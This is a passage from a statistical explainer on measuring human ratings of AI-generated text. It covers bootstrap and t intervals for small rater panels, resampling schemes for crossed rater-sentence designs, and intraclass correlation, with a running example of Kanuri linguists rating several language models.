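In an example with invented values that fit these facts, seven linguists each have a mean of 1.2, one has a mean of 4.1 and two have means of 6.8, for an average of exactly 2.61. The example ignores the choice of sentences to keep the arithmetic simple. Drawing two linguists with replacement then has six possible outcomes.

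| Linguists drawn | Chance | Panel's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the seven low scorers | 49% | 1.20 |
| One low scorer and the middle one | 14% | 2.65 |
| One low and one high scorer | 28% | 4.00 |
| The middle one twice | 1% | 4.10 |
| The middle one and a high scorer | 4% | 5.45 |
| Both from the two high scorers | 4% | 6.80 |

Both draws come from the two high scorers 4% of the time. That is more than 2.5%, so the interval reaches all the way up to 6.8. It starts at 1.2 and is 5.6 points wide, close to the published 5.86. The same calculation for larger panels gives:

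| Linguists drawn | Interval | Width | Published width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 to 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.86 |
| 3 | 1.2 to 5.0 | 3.8 | |
| 4 | 1.2 to 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.91 |
| 10 | 1.2 to 4.0 | 2.8 | |

The interval widens between three and four linguists. When raters fall into separate groups, a small panel's mean can take only a few values, so the end of the interval jumps from one value to the next. With four linguists, panels with a mean of 5.4 or more make up 2.96% of all draws, just above the 2.5% cutoff, so the interval ends at 5.4. If they fell below the cutoff, it would end at 4.7 and be 3.5 points wide. The published width of 3.91 lies between the widths of these two intervals, roughly as expected if the choice of sentences smoothed out the jumps. This could be why GPT-4o's ratio was 0.67, lower than the rule's 0.71.

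Random variation in the resampling also matters more than usual near such a jump. Hesterberg considers 1,000 resamples adequate for rough work and recommends at least 10,000 when accuracy matters. In this reconstruction, about one in five runs with 1,000 resamples would give the narrower interval for four linguists, but almost no runs with 10,000 would.

The bounded scale pushes the ratio in the opposite direction. The ten invented means have a standard deviation of 2.26, so the square-root formula gives two linguists an interval 6.3 wide, which is wider than the whole scale and starts at −0.5, an impossible score. The scale's limits shorten the two-linguist interval, so it narrows less as linguists are added, and the ratio in the reconstruction is 0.75. With ten linguists the limits have little effect, and the formula gives the same width as the exact calculation, 2.8.

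Two opposed groups are close to the worst case for any average. According to *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* (2016), a paper on measuring how users judge the quality of services, the largest possible standard deviation of ratings with mean *u* on a scale from 1 to 7 is

$$\sqrt{(u-1)(7-u)}$$

The standard deviation of ratings on a 1-to-7 scale is largest when everyone answers either 1 or 7. For a mean of 2.61, that maximum is 2.66. The linguists' reconstructed ratings have a standard deviation of 2.26, which is 73% of the maximum variance. At that level of disagreement, it would take about 79 linguists to get an interval one point wide.

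Even the width of 5.86 depends on very few people. Drawing with replacement assumes that two in ten of all Kanuri linguists would rate GPT-4o's text very highly, as two of these ten did. If the researchers had drawn without replacement, so that nobody could appear twice on a panel, the two high scorers would have been drawn together in only one of 45 possible pairs, or 2.2%. That is just under the cut, so the reconstructed interval would have ended at 5.45. Ten people are also too few to show how common it is for Kanuri linguists to prefer GPT-4o. Three of the ten ranked it first, and if they were a random sample, the share of all Kanuri linguists who would do the same could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

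### Why whole linguists

The result depends heavily on drawing each linguist together with all of their ratings. *LongEval* (2023), which covers human evaluation of long summaries, instead draws annotators afresh for every text. That makes sense if many different people each rate a few texts. In the Kanuri reconstruction, it would give each of the 50 sentences its own random pair of linguists. Generous and strict pairs would average out over the sentences, and GPT-4o's two-linguist interval would be about 0.9 points wide instead of 5.6. That is too narrow for a real panel of two, because the same two people rate all 50 sentences and their generosity or strictness doesn't average out.

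Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect on real ratings. They used 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had labelled for safety. They simulated two models, one slightly worse than the other, and tested whether the difference was significant. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept each rater's ratings together. In a second dataset, fixed groups of people had each rated a batch of 20 social media comments. Keeping the groups together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

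This analysis requires a consistent ID for each rater across all items, which many public datasets omit. Pandita and colleagues also caution that resampling a limited pool is an imperfect substitute for recruiting more raters. Their largest pools had thousands of raters, so the caution applies even more to a pool of ten.

### Showing each linguist's mean

In the reconstruction, no linguist scores GPT-4o between 2 and 3, though a reader who saw only the mean of 2.61 and the interval from 1.2 to 4.0 would probably assume that most do. Even panels of two rarely average close to 2.61, since 77% of them average either 1.2 or 4.0.

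The same problem is common in other fields. In *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues (2015) constructed datasets with nearly identical means and standard errors. In one, a single outlier caused the difference between two groups, and in another the values seemed to fall into two clusters. Readers could not have told the datasets apart from a bar graph. Of the 703 physiology articles they reviewed, 85.6% contained a bar graph and only 13.4% had a plot showing every data point, although samples were often tiny. They recommend showing all the data when a sample is small.

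Ten linguists' means fit on one line: 1.2 seven times, 4.1 once, and 6.8 twice. The split is then obvious, and someone will ask what the high scorers saw in the text. DeRenzi and colleagues published a grid of every linguist's mean for every model next to their plot of the intervals. The grid shows that the linguists split into two groups over GPT-4o, whereas the wide interval alone could also have come from ten linguists spread evenly along the scale.

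### Simulated studies and real ones

The Kanuri widths describe how much results would vary across many possible studies with *k* linguists each. Hesterberg calls this a what-if question. A researcher with 100 observations can draw samples of 200 to see how precise a larger study would be, but shouldn't report the resulting interval as the study's own, because it would be narrower than 100 observations can justify. DeRenzi and colleagues instead drew fewer linguists than they had. Their two-linguist interval is useful for planning a study, but their best estimate for GPT-4o should use all ten linguists and all 100 sentences.

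A team with only two linguists would calculate a different interval, because it has no other eight people to draw from. Naderi and colleagues simulated that situation for speech quality. They computed a bootstrap interval from each simulated set of votes alone, then averaged the widths. The two approaches give similar answers with dozens of votes, but they would not with two Kanuri linguists, since 21 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two low scorers, who barely disagree about GPT-4o.

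## Why bootstrap intervals mislead with two to five raters

Any statistics package can bootstrap two to five raters, but the resulting interval will usually be much too narrow.

### Too few people to resample

In the invented table, raters A, B and C gave a model mean scores of 5, 3 and 4. Drawing three raters with replacement can produce only ten different panels, ignoring order, with means from 3 (B drawn three times) to 5 (A drawn three times). In general, *k* raters give $\binom{2k-1}{k}$ different panels, which is 3 for two raters and 126 for five. Running 10,000 resamples instead of 1,000 just repeats the same panels more often.

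A resample of the three raters contains only B, the strictest, in one draw out of 27, or 3.7% of the time. That is more than 2.5%, so the 95% interval starts at B's mean of 3. By the same reasoning, it ends at 5, the most generous rater's mean. With two or three raters, the bootstrap interval always runs from the strictest rater's mean to the most generous one's. With four or more, it is narrower. It can never be wider, because an average of the raters' means can't fall outside their range.

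This limits how often the interval can contain the true mean. Suppose that half of all suitable raters would score the model above its true mean and half below. Two random raters then fall on the same side half the time, and whenever they do, the interval misses. Three raters all fall on the same side a quarter of the time. The interval therefore contains the true mean at most $1 - 2^{1-k}$ of the time, which is 50% for two raters, 75% for three, 88% for four and 94% for five. If raters split unevenly around the true mean, the limit is lower still. (This ignores the error from the choice of sentences, which is usually small by comparison.)

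The bootstrap also underestimates how much raters vary. It treats the *k* raters as the whole population, so it divides the sum of their squared distances from their own mean by *k*. But raters are closer, on average, to their own mean than to the true one, which is why the usual formula for a sample's variance divides by *k* − 1. On average, the bootstrap's estimate is therefore only (*k* − 1)/*k* of the true variance between raters, which is half with two raters, two thirds with three and 80% with five. For A, B and C, it gives a standard error of 0.47 instead of 0.58.

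Averaging over many small panels doesn't remove this bias. Hesterberg once taught a bootstrap course to staff at the British welfare department, who wanted to bootstrap a survey of welfare cheating with only two people in each stratum (subgroup). The standard error would have been about 29% too small (a factor of $\sqrt{1/2}$), however many strata there were. A study with two raters in each of ten languages has the same problem if it resamples raters within each language to get an interval for the overall average.

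Improved bootstrap methods remain unreliable with very small panels. Hesterberg suggests using more extreme percentiles, such as the 0.1th and 99.9th for five observations. This helps a lot in somewhat larger samples, but coverage with five is still poor, and the interval can't extend beyond the raters' own means. The "bootstrap t" was the most accurate method overall in Hesterberg's simulations, but it divides by each resample's standard error. With two raters, half of the resamples contain the same person twice, so that standard error is zero.

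### A t interval on the raters' means

A better choice for a small panel is an older formula. Average each rater's scores for the model, so that *k* raters give *k* numbers, and calculate

$$\bar{y} \pm t_{k-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the raters' means, and $t_{k-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal one. We use $t_{k-1}$ instead of the usual 1.96 because *s* is only an estimate. Its value is 12.71 for two raters, 4.30 for three, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten.

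| Raters | Distinct resamples | Share of rater variance the bootstrap finds | Upper limit on the bootstrap interval's coverage | Half-width of the t interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 50% | 8.98 *s* |
| 3 | 10 | 67% | 75% | 2.48 *s* |
| 5 | 126 | 80% | 94% | 1.24 *s* |
| 10 | 92,378 | 90% | 99.8% | 0.72 *s* |

For A, B and C, *s* is 1, so the t interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.5. That covers most of the scale, but three raters whose means are a point apart don't justify a much narrower interval. With two raters the formula is close to useless, because their means would have to agree to within 0.08 points to give an interval one point wide.

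The multiplier for two raters is so large because two people from a very divided population will sometimes agree by chance. When that happens, *s* is far too small and the interval may miss the true value. The intervals have to be very wide the rest of the time to keep the misses down to 5%.

A third rater therefore helps far more than the square-root rule predicts. Under that rule, going from two raters to three makes the interval 1.2 times narrower, but for a given *s* the t interval becomes 3.6 times narrower, because the team can estimate much better how much raters differ. *Student's t-Distribution* (Gladkoff, Han and Nenadic, 2023) applied the method to translation quality when only two human scores are available, and also concluded that even one extra observation greatly improves confidence.

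Each rater's scores form a cluster, so a study with few raters has a problem similar to the one economists face when their data come from a few large clusters, such as states or schools. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) reports that even one of the better bootstrap methods tends to deteriorate as the number of clusters falls. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026), which tested a method for estimating the effects of policies, found that bootstrap tests with few clusters detected nonexistent effects too often, sometimes much too often. The jackknife, which recalculates the result with one cluster left out at a time, was generally much more reliable, though it also sometimes failed when a policy had affected only a few clusters.

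For a simple mean, leaving out one rater at a time gives the same standard error as the t formula, $s/\sqrt{k}$. It also shows which rater affects the result most.

### When the t interval fails too

The t interval assumes that the raters are an independent random sample of the people who could have done the job. In practice, raters are often colleagues or friends of friends. They may have learned the same written standard and agree more than strangers would, and no formula can correct for that.

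The interval also leaves out the variation that comes from which sentences were sampled. If the sample happens to contain easy sentences, every rater's mean goes up together and *s* doesn't change. In the earlier variance example, with three raters and 100 sentences, this omits only 0.010 of a total variance of 0.280. With ten sentences, it would omit a quarter of the total variance.

The third assumption is that raters' means are roughly normally distributed. Mild departures from normality cause less error in the t interval than the bootstrap's faults cause in its interval. For a strongly skewed population, Hesterberg found the t interval more accurate than the ordinary bootstrap interval for samples of up to 34.

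Two opposed groups of raters are a much bigger departure. In Kanuri, 29% of the possible panels of three would consist entirely of linguists whose mean scores for GPT-4o were between 1.0 and 1.4. The t interval for such a panel couldn't reach above 1.9, but the average of all ten linguists was about 2.6. The t interval would therefore miss that average for at least 29% of panels, instead of the intended 5%.

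With the reconstructed means used earlier (seven linguists at 1.2, one at 4.1 and two at 6.8), any panel of three that includes at least one of the higher raters gives a t interval wider than the whole scale. So the team would get either a narrow interval in the wrong place or one too wide to be useful. The bootstrap does about as badly, with intervals that miss the mean of all ten linguists for 30% of panels. Using five linguists would reduce the chance of a panel made up entirely of low raters to 8%.

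### Ratings, sentences or raters

A team that bootstraps must also choose whether to resample single ratings, sentences with all their ratings, raters with all their ratings, or both raters and sentences. These choices can give very different intervals from the same data.

In the variance example, treating 300 ratings from three raters as independent gave a standard error of about 0.10 instead of 0.53. Bootstrapping the same data would give these standard errors on average:

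| What the team draws | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Single ratings | 0.09 |
| Sentences | 0.11 |
| Raters | 0.42 |
| Raters and sentences | 0.44 |
| *Correct value* | *0.53* |

Resampling sentences is hardly better than resampling single ratings, because every resample contains the same three raters and their leniency never varies. Resampling raters gives a standard error of 0.42, which is much closer to the correct value. It is still too small, mainly because the bootstrap shrinks the variance by a factor of (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of raters. Multiplying the standard error by $\sqrt{3/2}$ corrects for this and brings it to 0.52. Even then, the team would need the t multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96.

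Resampling only the sentences is legitimate if the team wants to know how these same three people would score other sentences by the model, which means treating the raters as fixed. A publisher whose two editors approve every text, for example, may care only about those two editors. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) had three readers score every essay in one phase of a study of Korean writing, and its reliability analysis treats them as fixed because they "form the panel of interest". That is reasonable if the conclusions are about those three readers. But a team that wants to claim that one model writes better Hausa than another is making a claim about Hausa readers in general, so it has to treat its raters as a sample.

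An intermediate case can matter for very small languages. If only seven people are qualified to judge the text and the team picked three of them at random, the standard finite population correction multiplies the rater variance by 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. The team can use this correction only if it can list every qualified person, which nobody could do for Kanuri, with its millions of speakers.

DeRenzi and colleagues scored their speech recognisers by comparing the output with fixed transcripts. There were no raters to sample, so they calculated intervals by resampling only the test items, 1,000 times.

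### Why no bootstrap is exact for crossed data

Resampling both raters and sentences in a crossed design does not always give a variance for the overall mean that approaches the correct value as their numbers grow, even though both are samples. *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (McCullagh, 2000) proves that the same is true of every resampling scheme whose random draws don't depend on the scores.

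The proof starts from a formula that does work. It uses the mean squares from an analysis of variance:

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) \approx \frac{MS_{\text{raters}} + MS_{\text{sentences}} - MS_{\text{residual}}}{kn}$$

This estimate is correct on average, but it can be negative because of the minus sign. McCullagh showed that every quadratic function of the scores that approaches the correct value can also be negative. A bootstrap variance is a quadratic function of the scores too, but it can never be negative because it is an average of squares, so it can't approach the correct value.

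In the invented table of three raters and four sentences, the mean squares are 4 for raters, 2 for sentences and 0 for the residual. The formula gives a variance of 6/12, and so a standard error of 0.71. Bootstrapping both raters and sentences gives a standard error of 0.59, and bootstrapping individual ratings gives 0.31.

McCullagh also tried splitting each score into a rater part, a sentence part and a residual, resampling the three separately and adding them up. The variance was identical to that from drawing raters and sentences. The proof might not apply to a scheme whose draws depend on the scores. McCullagh thought one such scheme was very unlikely to work but couldn't rule it out.

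In a large study, resampling both raters and sentences counts the residual variance about three times, and making the study larger does not remove this error. The residual is one-off noise that affects both the raters' means and the sentences' means. Resampling raters counts it once, resampling sentences counts it again, and combining the two adds it a third time.

### Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap

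Counting the residual three times is often harmless. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied the method of drawing both for very large and incomplete tables, such as films rated by customers. For a rating study, the steps are:

1. Draw *k* raters from the *k*, with replacement.
2. Separately draw *n* sentences from the *n*, with replacement.
3. Keep every score where a drawn rater meets a drawn sentence. If the rater and the sentence both came up twice, that score counts four times.
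4. Calculate the mean, and repeat.

Suppose there are *N* ratings in total. Let $\nu_A$ be the average number of ratings that share a rater with a given rating, counting itself, and $\nu_B$ the same for sentences. In a full table, $\nu_A = n$ and $\nu_B = k$. Owen compares three variances:

| | Variance of the mean, multiplied by *N* |
|---|---|
| Correct | $\nu_A V_{\text{rater}} + \nu_B V_{\text{sentence}} + V_{\text{residual}}$ |
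| Drawing single ratings | about $V_{\text{rater}} + V_{\text{sentence}} + V_{\text{residual}}$ |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | about $(\nu_A + 2)V_{\text{rater}} + (\nu_B + 2)V_{\text{sentence}} + 3V_{\text{residual}}$ |

Owen's main example was a Netflix dataset of about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers. There, ν was about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. Resampling individual ratings would therefore understate the films' part of the variance by a factor of about 56,200, while the pigeonhole bootstrap would overstate it by 2 parts in 56,200. Owen used the pigeonhole bootstrap to test whether Sunday ratings (average 3.616) were higher than Tuesday ratings (average 3.596). The difference was about eight times its standard deviation across the resamples, too large to attribute to chance. The method also works when some raters are more erratic than others, and it doesn't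 require fitting a statistical model.

In *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, Owen and Eckles (2011) extended the approach to three or more crossed factors, such as raters, prompts and models in a rating study. They argue that overstating a variance by at most a factor of three is far better than understating it by a factor of 56,200. They also note that researchers had used the two-factor version on educational test data since 1987.

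*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) recommends the pigeonhole bootstrap for experiments in which people respond to a set of items, because it is conservative (it errs towards wide intervals) and therefore valid. That reasoning fails with few raters because Owen's approximation treats 1 divided by the number of raters as negligible, and with three raters it is a third. In the variance example, the pigeonhole bootstrap adds 0.004 to the variance by overcounting the residual, but loses 0.089 because it captures only two thirds of the rater variance. Its standard error is 0.44 when it should be 0.53. With 100 sentences and the same variances, the method would underestimate the variance on average with fewer than about 60 raters.

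### What happens with real ratings

Pandita and colleagues ran the most direct test of these choices on human ratings of AI output, using three datasets. In DICES, the set of chatbot conversations described earlier, all 123 raters rated every conversation. In Toxicity, 17,280 raters rated 107,620 social media comments, with a fixed group of raters for each batch. D3code contains 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness.

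They compared three ways of resampling. The first draws items and raters separately and uses every drawn rater for every drawn item, like the pigeonhole bootstrap. The second draws items, then draws raters anew for each item from the people who rated it, so a rater's habits don't carry over from one item to the next. The third draws whole batches, then items and raters within each batch.

For each of two simulated models, the simulation redrew human labels for the same items, then randomly changed a fraction of the second model's labels to make it slightly worse. It repeated this 1,000 times for each setting, then calculated p-values by comparing the gap between the models with the gaps that appeared when the two models' labels were mixed at random. Total budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 100 ratings per item.

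The table compares the second method, which ignores who rated what, with whichever of the other methods fits the dataset. "Accuracy" is how often a model's majority label matches the human majority label. "Label error" is how far the model's spread of labels is from the human spread.

| Dataset and measure | Labels changed | Result | Ignoring rater links | Keeping rater links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
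| DICES, accuracy | 30% | p-value with 5,000 ratings | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| DICES, label error | 30% | p-value with 1,000 ratings | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| DICES, accuracy | 20% | Ratings needed | 25,000 | Not reached with 50,000 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | Ratings needed | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, label error | 30% | Ratings needed | 500 | 1,000 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 20% | Ratings needed | 1,000 | 5,000 |

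Keeping each rater's labels together weakened the evidence in every row. In the first row, both p-values are still below 0.05, so a researcher would have reached the same conclusion either way. The conclusion changed when the models were closer together. A researcher who ignored which ratings came from the same rater would have expected 25,000 DICES ratings to be enough, but even 50,000 were not.

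The fivefold increase for Toxicity is approximate, because the study tested only a few widely spaced budgets. The requirement was between 250 and 500 ratings in one case and between 1,000 and 2,500 in the other, so the ratio could be anything from 2 to 10. Pandita and colleagues report only the second method for D3code, so their results don't show whether the effect holds there too.

These are also labels for safety and offensiveness, not ratings of text quality. People disagree about what is offensive for different reasons than they disagree about whether a sentence is natural Kanuri, so the effect may differ in size for quality ratings. It should still go in the same direction, because that depends only on raters having consistent habits, as the Kanuri linguists did.

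Pandita and colleagues also cut DICES to five raters and reran the simulations as if those five were the whole dataset. The p-values then behaved much like those from Toxicity. They suggest this may be because both datasets had few raters. To simulate 100 ratings of a conversation, the program drew each of the five raters about 20 times and never used ratings from the other 118.

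## Intraclass correlation and how it grows with raters

The intervals so far describe how precisely a study measures one model's mean. A team that wants to filter out bad sentences needs to know how far it can trust each sentence's score. DeRenzi and colleagues measured this in Kanuri with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things rated, in this case one model's sentences.

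### Real differences and error

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe the ICC as the variance of interest divided by that variance plus the unwanted variance:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{sentence}}}{V_{\text{sentence}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

An ICC near 1 means that sentences get different scores because they differ in quality. At 0.5, half of the variation is error.

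What counts as error depends on how the team will use the scores. If it relies on one rater, the error includes that rater's residual and how generous the rater is. With only one model in the calculation, leniency and rater-by-model interaction have the same effect, which is to raise or lower all of the rater's scores together, so we can add their variances and call the sum $V_{\text{rater}}$. If the team averages *k* raters instead, the error variance is *k* times smaller and the sentences differ as much as before:

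$$\text{ICC}(2,k) = \frac{V_{\text{sentence}}}{V_{\text{sentence}} + (V_{\text{rater}} + V_{\text{residual}})/k}$$

The invented variances from earlier were 1.0 for sentences, 0.8 for leniency and interaction together, and 1.0 for the residual. They give an ICC of 0.36 for one rater, 0.63 for the average of three and 0.85 for the average of ten.

### A worked example

The three raters in the first invented table agreed perfectly about which sentences were better. In this version, rater A scores sentence 1 higher and sentence 4 lower than before, and rater B does the opposite. All the averages stay the same.

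| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Sentence's mean | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | **4** |

We can estimate the ICC from the mean squares:

- **Sentences.** Two of the sentence means are one point from the overall mean of 4. Each is an average of three scores, so the sum of squares is 3 × 2 = 6. Dividing by 3 (the number of sentences minus one) gives a mean square of 2.
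- **Raters.** Two of the rater means are one point from 4, and each is an average of four scores. The sum of squares is 4 × 2 = 8, and dividing by 2 gives 4.
- **Residual.** From the averages alone, we would expect A to give sentence 1 a 5, because A scores one point above the mean and sentence 1 is average. A gave it a 6. Four of the twelve scores are one point off in this way, so the sum of squares is 4. Dividing by 3 × 2 = 6 gives 0.67.

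The formula for the average of *k* raters is

$$\text{ICC}(2,k) = \frac{MS_{\text{sentences}} - MS_{\text{residual}}}{MS_{\text{sentences}} + (MS_{\text{raters}} - MS_{\text{residual}})/n}$$

which here is (2 − 0.67)/(2 + 3.33/4) = 0.47. So slightly more than half of the variation in the three-rater averages is error. The formula works because the sentences' mean square contains *k* times the sentence variance plus the residual variance. Subtracting the residual mean square leaves only the part that comes from real differences.

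### Which ICC to report

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six versions of the ICC, and the notation ICC(2,*k*) comes from them. The second number tells whether the coefficient describes one rater or the average of *k*. The first number stands for one of three designs:

1. A different random set of raters scores each sentence, as often happens in crowdsourcing. Nobody can then separate leniency from the residual.
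2. The same raters score every sentence, and they are a random sample of the people who could have done it.
3. The same raters score every sentence, and the team is interested only in them.

The second design counts differences in raters' leniency as error, so its coefficient measures agreement, meaning whether raters give the same scores. The third design excludes those differences, so its coefficient measures consistency, meaning whether raters put the sentences in the same order with similar gaps between scores.

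| | Agreement | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | ICC(2,1) = 0.23 | ICC(3,1) = 0.40 |
| Average of three raters | ICC(2,3) = 0.47 | ICC(3,3) = 0.67 |

All four values describe the same twelve scores. In the original table, where the raters differed only in leniency, both consistency values would be 1, but ICC(2,3) would be 0.67. Shrout and Fleiss calculated an even wider range from one set of 24 scores, given by four judges to six targets, with coefficients from 0.17 for ICC(1,1) to 0.91 for ICC(3,4). An ICC is therefore almost meaningless without its version, and they complained that many researchers didn't report it.

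Statisticians have disagreed about whether consistency counts as reliability. John Bartko held that it never does for raters. Shrout and Fleiss disagreed, giving the example of a study that correlates one panel's average ratings with another variable. Adding a point to all of a rater's scores doesn't change the correlation, so leniency shouldn't count as error there. Consistency is similarly enough for sorting sentences from best to worst. But a team that keeps every sentence with a score above 5.0 needs agreement, because a generous panel would let more sentences through.

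Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three single-rater versions of the intraclass correlation. If the three values are nearly equal, raters do not differ systematically in leniency. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, some raters are systematically more lenient than others, and researchers should report both values. In the 2026 study *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, the three versions were identical for each essay topic. This can mean the raters were equally strict, but it can also happen when a column labelled "rater 1" contains scores from many people, because their differences in leniency are then counted in the residual.

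### Adding raters

If a single rater's ICC is $\rho$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the ICC of an average of *k* raters:

$$\text{ICC of the average} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published this formula in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes with more questions. In the worked example, $\rho$ for agreement is 0.229, so the formula gives 3 × 0.229/(1 + 2 × 0.229) = 0.47, which matches the value calculated from the mean squares.

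The formula is easier to follow as a ratio of real variance to error variance. This ratio is $\rho/(1-\rho)$ for one rater and *k* times that for *k* raters. An ICC of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 1, an ICC of 0.75 to 3, and an ICC of 0.9 to 9. Whatever the task, raising the ICC from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore takes three times as many raters, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 takes nine times as many.

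Averaging ratings can hide how unreliable each rater is. Shrout and Fleiss describe a 1972 study by Marjorie Bayes in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. The average of all 30 ratings had a reliability of 0.90, which Bayes correctly reported. But she also drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30 (about 0.23 when calculated from the 0.90 with the Spearman-Brown formula). Shrout and Fleiss advise reporting the reliability of both the average and a single observer in such a case.

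### Adding sentences

Rating more sentences only helps the team estimate the ICC. It does not make the score of any one sentence more reliable, so the number of sentences, *n*, does not appear in the Spearman-Brown formula or in the definition of the ICC.

Suppose the average of six raters' scores has a true ICC of 0.5. The table shows what studies of different sizes would find. It uses the consistency version of the ICC, for which Shrout and Fleiss give an exact confidence interval if the effects are normally distributed.

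| Sentences | Average estimate over many studies | 95% interval if a study's estimate is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | −0.2 to 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.69 |
| 200 | 0.49 | 0.38 to 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

(An estimate or the end of an interval can be negative, though a share of variance can't.)

Ten sentences provide almost no information about reliability, and the resulting estimate is too low on average. Shrout and Fleiss point out this bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. The average estimate therefore rises with the sample size *n* at first and then levels off, even though the raters' reliability stays the same.

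Rating more sentences makes an estimate of agreement more precise only up to a point. ICC(2,*k*) depends on how much raters differ in leniency, and a three-rater study has only three raters from which to estimate that. With the invented variances, the true ICC(2,3) is 0.63, but even with unlimited sentences, 95% of three-rater studies would produce estimates between 0.43 and 0.75.

### The Kanuri results

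DeRenzi and colleagues calculated ICC(2,*k*) separately for each of the four models, using many combinations of the number of linguists and the number of sentences. For each combination, they averaged the ICC over 1,000 bootstrap samples drawn from the ten linguists and 100 sentences. They wanted to find the smallest study that reached 0.5, the threshold for "moderate" reliability in one common guideline.

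| Model | Smallest study with a mean ICC(2,*k*) of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 linguists, 50 sentences |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 linguists, 35 sentences |
| GPT-4o | Not reached with 10 linguists |
| GPT-4.5 | Not reached with 10 linguists |

DeRenzi and colleagues found that the number of linguists affected the ICC more than the number of sentences did, as the formulas predict. The small-sample bias is probably why the number of sentences made any difference. If so, the 50 and 35 sentences are roughly where the estimate had nearly stopped rising, not a requirement for reliable scores.

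A mean over 1,000 samples also varies much less than the result of one study. A team that had six linguists rate 50 sentences from Claude 3.5 Sonnet could easily get an ICC of 0.3 or 0.6.

GPT-4o's low ICC values are partly explained by differences between the linguists' mean scores. These means had a variance of at least 4, which adds an error variance of at least 0.4 to an average of ten linguists. For that average to reach an ICC of 0.5, the real differences between GPT-4o's sentences would have needed a variance of at least 0.4. The consistency version of the ICC ignores differences between the linguists' means and could have been higher, but the researchers did not publish it for any model.

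### How many linguists would higher values need?

If the average of *k* raters' scores has an ICC of exactly 0.5, its error variance equals the real variance. One rater's error variance is then *k* times the real variance, which gives a single-rater ICC of 1/(*k* + 1). For one linguist, this is about 1/7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1/6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When one linguist scored one sentence by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the error variance was therefore about six times the real variance.

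To find how many raters would reach a target ICC, *R*, we can turn the Spearman-Brown formula round:

$$k = \frac{R\,(1-\rho)}{\rho\,(1-R)}$$

The next table applies both formulas to the two Claude models, extrapolating from one published threshold per model. DeRenzi and colleagues calculated only the two values of 0.50.

| Linguists | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
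| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.45 | **0.50** |
| 6 | **0.50** | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 45 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 54 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

With the usual three raters, about two thirds of the variation in sentence scores would be error. Reaching an ICC of 0.75 would take about 18 linguists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reaching 0.9 would take about 54 and 45, which is probably more than a project that found ten Kanuri linguists could recruit. For the two OpenAI models, a single linguist's ICC must have been below 1/11, so 0.75 would take more than 30 linguists and 0.9 more than 90.

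For comparison, the single-rating ICCs in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* ranged from 0.47 to 0.78 across topics for the training essays, the largest part of the data. At the low end, one essay rater was nearly as reliable as six Kanuri linguists together, though essays probably differ more in quality than short sentences by one model.

The extrapolated numbers are rough. The ICC for five linguists may have been just under 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which case a single linguist's ICC would be close to 1/6 and 15 linguists would be enough to reach 0.75. The formula also assumes that additional linguists would disagree as much as the first ten, and for the same kinds of reasons. If the project had to recruit less experienced linguists, their ratings might be noisier.

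Shrout and Fleiss deal with some of this uncertainty by planning from the lower confidence limit of $\rho$ instead of the estimate. If a team's pilot with six raters and 50 sentences gives a consistency ICC of 0.5 for the six-rater average, the confidence interval for that average starts at 0.25. This lower limit corresponds to a variance ratio of 1/3 for the average and 1/18 for one rater. To be fairly sure of reaching 0.75, the team would have to plan for 54 raters instead of the 18 calculated from the estimate.

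### If the same linguist can count twice

Another problem with the Kanuri values, which could be serious, is that it's unclear whether DeRenzi and colleagues drew linguists with replacement when calculating the ICC. They state that they did so for their confidence intervals, but for the ICC they write only that they used "bootstrap sampling". That usually means drawing with replacement, but some researchers use the term loosely for picking random subsets, in which nobody appears twice.

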